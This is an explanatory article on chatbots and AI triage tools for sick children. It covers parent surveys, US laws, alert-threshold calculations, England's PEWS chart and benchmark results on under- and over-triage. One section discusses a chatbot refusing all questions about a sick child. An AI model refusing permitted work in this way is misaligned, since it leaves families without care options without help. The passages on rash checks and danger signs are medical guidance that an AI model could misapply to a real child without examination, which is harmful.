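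*AI and Parenting*, a survey by the Chicago hospital Lurie Children's, found that 31% of parents had followed AI advice over their own instincts. Of those, 30% had done so on a health question, or about 9% of all the parents surveyed. This could do good or harm, depending on whether the instinct was right. Parents may also struggle to judge the advice by reading it. In a 2024 University of Kansas study, described in Fox News' *Parents trust AI medical advice more than doctors, researchers find*, parents saw little difference between text on children's health from ChatGPT and from experts. Where their ratings differed, they found ChatGPT more trustworthy.

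Sometimes the user is the child. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) reports that 19% of US adolescents and young adults asked chatbots for mental health advice in 2025, up from 13% a year earlier. A chatbot therefore needs to find out the patient's age and who is typing.

Clinicians also use language models when caring for children, as in the Nairobi trial. But the clinical officers there could examine the child and reject the model's advice, which a parent at home is much less able to do.

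### What companies say and what the law forbids

The leading AI companies now offer health products to consumers, according to the urgent-care journal JUCM. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The company's October 2025 usage policies also prohibit tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Users seem to ask chatbots for diagnoses anyway. JUCM cites a survey of 8,000 US adults in which requests for a diagnosis based on symptoms were among the most common health queries, at 56%.

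Chatbot companies' age limits don't protect young patients, because they apply to the account holder. OpenAI has allowed teenagers to use ChatGPT from the age of 13 with a parent's permission, while Anthropic has required users of Claude to be at least 18. A mother who asks about a newborn satisfies both rules.

Some states restrict how a chatbot may present itself. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI companies from using terms or design features that imply a licensed health professional is giving the advice. A company can't call its chatbot "Dr Lily, your child's paediatrician" if no doctor is involved. The law doesn't stop a chatbot from discussing a rash, or protect parents if its answer is wrong. Illinois went further in August 2025 by prohibiting AI therapy, although licensed therapists may still use AI for supporting tasks. According to the law firm McGuireWoods,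 developers must also consider the general laws on practising medicine.

### The harm of refusing

A company worried about these laws could make its chatbot refuse every question about a sick child. That would prevent wrong diagnoses, but some families would get no advice. DHInsights reports that in the KFF survey, about one in five people who use chatbots for health advice do so because they have no regular health care provider, and 19% because they can't afford care. Younger people and those with low incomes gave these reasons most often.

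In the earlier example with two thresholds, the tool should abstain at probabilities between 10% and 75%. If abstaining did three times as much harm, because the family had nowhere else to go, it would not be the best choice at any probability.

The calculation assumes the other harms stay the same, and they may not. A family without a doctor is also less likely to discover that a reassuring answer was wrong, which makes a missed illness more harmful. And a chatbot that is always available could discourage people from seeking care they could have had. KFF found that younger adults were more likely than older ones to skip the doctor after getting health advice from AI, though some of the people who did so may have got better.

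The best response is usually a partial answer. A chatbot can decline to name the cause of a rash and still explain how to ease the itching, which changes are dangerous and where to find free or cheap care. It should also ask whether the family can reach a doctor, pharmacist or nurse phone line that day, since "see your paediatrician" is useless to a family without one. The children's hospital CHOC's *Should you use ChatGPT for your child's health?* similarly accepts general advice from ChatGPT but tells parents to learn where professional guidance should begin.

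### A father asks about a rash

Suppose a father asks a chatbot at nine in the evening, "My daughter has red spots on her tummy. Is it chickenpox?" A good chatbot would ask how old she is before suggesting a diagnosis, because the same spots would be much more worrying in a newborn. If he replied that she was five weeks old, it would stop asking questions and tell him to get medical help that night.

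She is four. The chatbot now asks about warning signs in a single message, in case he doesn't come back to read another. Is she hard to wake, struggling to breathe or complaining of a stiff neck? Are her lips or face swollen? Do any spots stay visible when he presses the side of a clear glass against them? It adds that on dark skin he should also check paler areas, such as her palms and the soles of her feet. If the answer to any of these questions is yes, it says, he should call emergency services without waiting for a reply.

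He writes that she is playing and breathing normally, her neck and face are fine, and the spots fade under the glass. The chatbot then asks whether she has a fever or takes any medicine that weakens her immune system, because chickenpox can be dangerous for children with weakened immune systems. She has a slight fever and takes no medicine.

The chatbot answers only at this point: "This could be chickenpox, especially if the spots turn into itchy blisters over the next day or two. Insect bites and other viral rashes can look the same at this stage, so I can't confirm it from a description." It gives no percentage. It suggests giving her fluids and keeping her nails short, tells him not to give her aspirin or ibuprofen, and advises keeping her away from newborns, pregnant women and anyone with a weakened immune system. It repeats the warning signs, since a child who is well can become ill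 within a few hours, and tells him to call a doctor or nurse line if the fever lasts or the skin around a spot becomes hot and painful.

If he had written only that she was playing, the chatbot should have asked again about her breathing and the glass. If he had tried the glass and couldn't tell whether the spots faded, it should have advised him to get her examined that night.

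## Escalating a child who may be seriously ill

In the rash example, the chatbot told the father to call emergency services if his daughter was struggling to breathe, whatever the cause of her spots. Diagnostic software needs a similar rule, separate from its rules for naming a disease. A program may be unable to tell whether a two-year-old with an oxygen level of 86% has pneumonia, asthma or an inhaled object, but the child needs urgent care in all three cases. A program that can only name a disease or return "indeterminate" cannot warn anyone about the oxygen level.

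*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), a critique of language models in medicine, describes safe triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care) as a decision in which one catastrophic miss outweighs many false alarms. It also argues that an incomplete history should lower the threshold for escalation. Missing information is therefore a reason to get the child to a doctor sooner, as well as to withhold a diagnosis.

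### Setting the alert threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a child is seriously ill, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. If the tool raises an alarm, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it stays silent, the expected cost is *pM*. An alarm is the better choice when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pM*, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

The previous section assigned 2 units of harm to an unnecessary hospital trip and 100 to a missed emergency. With those values, the threshold for sending a child to hospital is a 2/102, or about 2%, chance of needing urgent care. The chatbot in that example sent only the youngest babies because 10% of them needed urgent care, compared with 1% of the older children.

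This threshold is far below the probability a tool would need to report a disease. A child with a 5% chance of meningitis probably doesn't have it, but should see a doctor immediately. The tool's probabilities must also be accurate at the low end, where few developers have many cases. If a stated risk of 1% is really 3%, the tool will fail to escalate a child it should.

### Alarms for a rare event

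Suppose a hospital monitors 10,000 children and 20 of them deteriorate. The table compares two invented settings of the same tool.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 60% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99% |
| True alarms | 17 | 12 |
| Missed children | 3 | 8 |
| False alarms | 499 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 3% | 11% |
| Total harm if a false alarm costs 2 | 1,298 | 1,000 |
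| Total harm if a false alarm costs 1 | 799 | 900 |

The sensitive setting gives 29 false alarms for each true one. It produces 404 more alarms than the strict setting and finds five more sick children, so about 1.2% of the extra alarms are correct. That is below the 2% threshold, so the strict setting does less harm overall. If a false alarm does only 1 unit of harm, the threshold falls to about 1% and the sensitive setting is better. A hospital could therefore justify a more sensitive alarm by making each response quicker and less disruptive.

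These figures count each child once, but a ward may score a child every four hours. If the 95% specificity applied to each score, and the scores were independent, 60% of healthy children would set off at least one false alarm in three days. Successive scores from the same child tend to be similar, so the real share would be lower. A buyer should ask whether the maker reports specificity per child or per measurement.

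Too many false alarms can also make staff respond more slowly or ignore alarms altogether, which is called alarm fatigue. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites research on medication alerts that found clinicians often overrode them. If staff acted on 60% of alarms under the sensitive setting and 90% under the strict one, the sensitive setting would lose its advantage, because staff would help about 10 of the 20 sick children under it and about 11 under the strict one.

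Staged alerts reduce the problem by starting with a response that takes little staff time. The tool might first ask a nurse to look at the child and repeat the measurements within 15 minutes, and call a doctor only if the concern remains. If the nurse's check confirmed 95% of the true alarms and dismissed 90% of the false ones, the doctor would get about 66 of the 516 alarms from the sensitive setting, and 16 of those would be true. This extra step would miss one more child and delay help for the others, so a child who is blue or unresponsive should go straight to the emergency team.

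The formula gives each stage its own threshold. If a nurse's check costs 0.2 units and an emergency team's visit costs 5, the thresholds are about 0.2% and 5%.

At RWJBarnabas Health, a US hospital group, the electronic record automatically alerts the emergency team when a patient's score on the Epic Deterioration Index, a machine-learning measure, is high enough. Pennic (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that mortality was 18% lower with these alerts. Xi (2026) notes in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* that the team also had more call-outs. The study found an association, so other changes in care could explain some of the difference. The result may not carry over to a children's ward, where deaths are much rarer.

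### Fixed danger signs and learned scores

A fixed danger sign triggers an alarm by itself. Doctors generally assess a baby under three months urgently if the baby's temperature is 38°C or more, because a serious bacterial infection can look like a minor illness at that age. Software needs only the baby's age and temperature to apply this rule, and a parent or nurse can see why the alarm went off. Most of these babies have a virus, so most of the alarms are false. But if 8% have a serious bacterial infection, that is still four times the 2% threshold.

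A learned score combines many measurements, using weights estimated from past patients. It can detect a child whose heart rate, breathing and blood tests are each only slightly abnormal but are all getting worse. But it can fail in groups that were rare in its training data, as Smart Triage did with newborns. A fixed rule for fever might have caught some of the sick newborns that Smart Triage classed as non-urgent.

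A tool can use both a score and a fixed list of danger signs if the signs always take priority. A high score should raise an alarm even when a child has no danger sign, but a low score should never cancel a danger sign. The list needs to stay short. If adding "vomiting" caught one more sick child but also raised 100 false alarms, only about 1% of the new alarms would be correct.

### England's chart for emergency departments

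In November 2026, NHS England published a national Paediatric Early Warning System (PEWS) for emergency departments. It combines a score with separate danger signs and uses no AI. RCPCH, the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health, explains how it works. Staff record six observations on a chart for the child's age group:

- breathing rate
- signs of laboured breathing
- oxygen level
- need for extra oxygen
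- heart rate
- the time that colour takes to return to the skin after someone presses it

An observation in the white area of the chart scores 0, yellow scores 1, orange 2 and pink 4. A child with an orange heart rate, a yellow breathing rate and otherwise normal readings scores 3. One very abnormal (pink) reading counts as much as two moderately abnormal (orange) ones. Blood pressure doesn't count towards the score, partly because a frightened child can have a falsely high reading.

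Other findings can lead to escalation whatever the score, including reduced consciousness, a new suspicion of sepsis, a clinician's intuition and a parent's concern. Before examining the child, staff ask the parent how the child has changed since the family decided to come, and record the answer as worse, better or the same.

More than 90 hospitals already use a version of the system on their wards, according to Healthcare Today's *Warning system to help A&E staff spot seriously ill children* (2026). Emergency departments are only starting. Staff should complete an online course before they use the new charts, and the course was not due until December 2026. Hospitals have until April 2028 to finish, according to *Open Source Is The ONLY Way You'll Get Digital PEWS Charts Everywhere!* (2026), a talk by Baw, a doctor and software developer. Baw doubts they can have digital versions by then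 because the specification is still a draft.

The evidence that PEWS prevents harm is limited. NHS England has reported lower cardiac-arrest rates in hospitals that adopted the ward version, but RCPCH cautions that the announcement has too little detail to show that PEWS was the cause. Hospitals that adopt a new system early may already be safer in other ways.

An AI tool for sick children should have to perform better than the PEWS chart at the same number of alarms. The comparison must include the parent's concern and the clinician's intuition, because both are part of PEWS alongside the numerical score.

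### A learned tool in Atlanta

Georgia Tech and Children's Healthcare of Atlanta are building such a tool, called ACCORD. The hospital's current warning score adds up a few measurements. According to Georgia Tech's *AI Tool Aims to Catch Critically Ill Children* (2026), ACCORD will analyse dozens of kinds of data, including laboratory results and nurses' observations, to predict deterioration hours before it becomes obvious. Mark Mai, an intensive-care doctor who co-leads the project, says that children who need emergency treatment when they reach intensive care die much more often than children moved there in a controlled way. Some of that difference must be because the first group is sicker, but earlier warning could still help.

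In September 2026, the team was training and testing the model on past hospital records. It had involved nurses early in the design and planned to build the tool into the hospital's record system. The project lasts three years, and ACCORD has not yet been shown to improve children's care.

Past records can mislead a model trained on them. If a nurse noticed a child getting worse and a doctor treated the child in time, the record shows worrying measurements followed by a good outcome. The model could learn that those measurements are harmless. Shadow deployment, in which the model runs on current patients but staff don't see its alarms, would show how many alarms to expect. Only a trial in which staff see the alarms can show whether they respond and whether children benefit.

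### Tests of chatbots' emergency advice

Most families decide whether to seek urgent care before a nurse has taken any measurements, and some ask a chatbot. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health days after OpenAI launched it. They gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. It had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours or going to the emergency department. Under-triage means advice less urgent than the patient needs, and over-triage means the opposite.

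| Type of case | Responses | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma attack | 32 | 28 (88%) | Not possible |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 (16%) | Not possible |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis or torn aorta | 128 | 0 | Not possible |
| Suitable for care at home | 128 | Not possible | 83 (65%) |

The study's best-known result, that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, comes from the first two rows (33 of 64), which cover just two illnesses. Including the four textbook emergencies, which the researchers tested separately, would lower the rate to 17%. Neither figure is a good estimate for emergencies in general, because a different asthma case could have changed the result greatly.

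How ChatGPT Health failed matters more than how often it failed. In the asthma case, its answers mentioned the patient's rising carbon dioxide, a sign of failing breathing, but discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences. In diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, all five errors occurred when the case included test results. Some of those results were normal, and the answers called them reassuring. A fixed rule would have prevented this, because a normal result could not have overridden the danger sign.

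ChatGPT Health's suicide warning failed in a similar way. For a patient with suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, it showed a crisis helpline in all 16 responses when the case described only symptoms, but in none when the case also included normal blood test results. Blood tests have no bearing on the risk of suicide. A tool that teenagers might use should show the helpline whenever a message describes suicidal thoughts, whatever else it contains.

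An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design was "a misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT performs in practice. According to Medical Economics, the company says ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, also criticise the study's format, which required a one-letter answer and ruled out clarifying questions.

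The objection is strong for the mild cases. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95% of them when it had no test results, and a few questions about a sore throat might have made it safe to recommend staying at home. The objection is weaker for the asthma case, where the answers already mentioned the danger sign. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that real users give less complete information than the study did, so ChatGPT Health is unlikely to perform better in real use. But a free-form answer could at least have told the patient when to go to hospital.

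Hua and colleagues gave 11 models 269 patient messages, let them answer freely instead of forcing a choice, and used GPT-5.5 to classify the advice. They then repeated the test, telling the models to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The table shows four of the models. "Urgent" includes same-day care as well as emergencies.

| Model | Urgent cases missed | False urgent advice | Urgent cases missed, with instruction | False urgent advice, with instruction |
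|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16% | 18% | 10% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20% | 10% | 14% | 8% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 6% | 20% | 20% | 6% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 86% | 2% | 57% | Under 1% |

Telling the models to be safe made five of the 11 miss more urgent cases. Gemini Flash Lite missed three of 51 urgent cases without the instruction and ten with it. HuatuoGPT-o1, a specialised medical model, missed the most. A company can't assume that telling a chatbot to be safe will make it safer.

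Even the best of these rates would produce many false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 families who ask about a sick child have an urgent problem, GPT-5.5's rates with the instruction imply 18 correct urgent warnings and 162 false ones. A test's overall accuracy can hide this if emergencies are far more common in the test than in real life. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy, but half of its 50 cases needed immediate emergency care.

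Results also vary by illness and model. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems. In the high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in four of 50 responses (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight (16%) and Grok 4.1 in eleven (22%). Over-triage rates across all cases were 5% to 7%. Hua and colleagues cite audits from 2015 and 2022 of symptom checkers, the older programs that many health websites offer. The 2022 audit found that their accuracy was still limited.

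The evidence on children is thinner. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) included no children, although asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis are important childhood emergencies. Its supplement shows that every prompt described the patient as a man or a woman. *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* (Narang, Addo and colleagues, 2026) used notes from 228,104 children's emergency visits. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini pairs of notes and asked which child was more urgently ill. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This measures how well the model ranks children, but not how many emergencies it would miss at a given threshold. Because clinicians wrote the notes, the result also doesn't show how the model would handle a parent's message.

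### Danger signs outside a tool's scope

Suppose a mother fills in an autism questionnaire about her 15-month-old son. The software is for children aged 18 months and over, so it should not give a result. But she has written in a comment box that he has had several bursts of sudden jerking since yesterday. The jerking could be a sign of a seizure disorder that needs treatment quickly.

There are good reasons for the software not to raise an alarm. Its maker has not tested it on children this young or for this purpose. An alarm may also bring extra regulation, since US law treats software for urgent decisions more strictly. If families learn that the questionnaire sometimes warns of danger, they may take the lack of a warning to mean that a child is well.

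Silence is still the worse choice because the mother's report suggests danger whether or not the autism algorithm works at 15 months. If even one in 20 children with such a report needed urgent treatment, the risk would be well above the 2% threshold. She may also think a doctor has read her comment. The software should therefore check for a short list of danger signs before it checks the child's age, so that an out-of-scope result can't end the process first.

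A tool used outside its scope should pass on a reported symptom, or a measurement outside the published range for the child's age, because neither relies on the tool's untested judgement. It should treat its algorithm's output more cautiously. For example, an adult chest X-ray program may mark a possible collapsed lung in a one-year-old, an age at which the Korean study found such a program unreliable. Paging the emergency team for every mark would waste a great deal of time, but ignoring a mark could lead to a child's death. The program could instead move the image to the top of the radiologist's list, with a note that nobody has validated the program at this age.

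The warning should give the observation, its source and the action needed, without naming a disease. For the boy with the jerking movements, it could read:

> You wrote that your son has had several bursts of sudden jerking since yesterday. He needs to see a doctor today. Call emergency services now if he is hard to wake, has trouble breathing or has a fit that doesn't stop. If you can do so safely, film the movements to show the doctor. This questionnaire is not an assessment of your son and cannot be used to identify the cause. It checks for only a few danger signs, so get help if anything else worries you.

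Shortening the observation to "possible epilepsy" would turn it into a diagnosis that the software cannot support, and could frighten the mother or lead the doctor to overlook other causes. The first two lines should contain the danger sign and what to do about it, because a frightened parent may read no further. Hua and colleagues show a poorly ordered answer from ChatGPT-5.5 to a dizzy user, which mixed home remedies, emergency warnings and possible causes, and asked the necessary questions only at the end.

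If a clinic runs the questionnaire, the warning should also go to a named member of staff, as in an ordinary handover but with a deadline of minutes. The mother should still see her message immediately, because she is the one who can take the child to a doctor.
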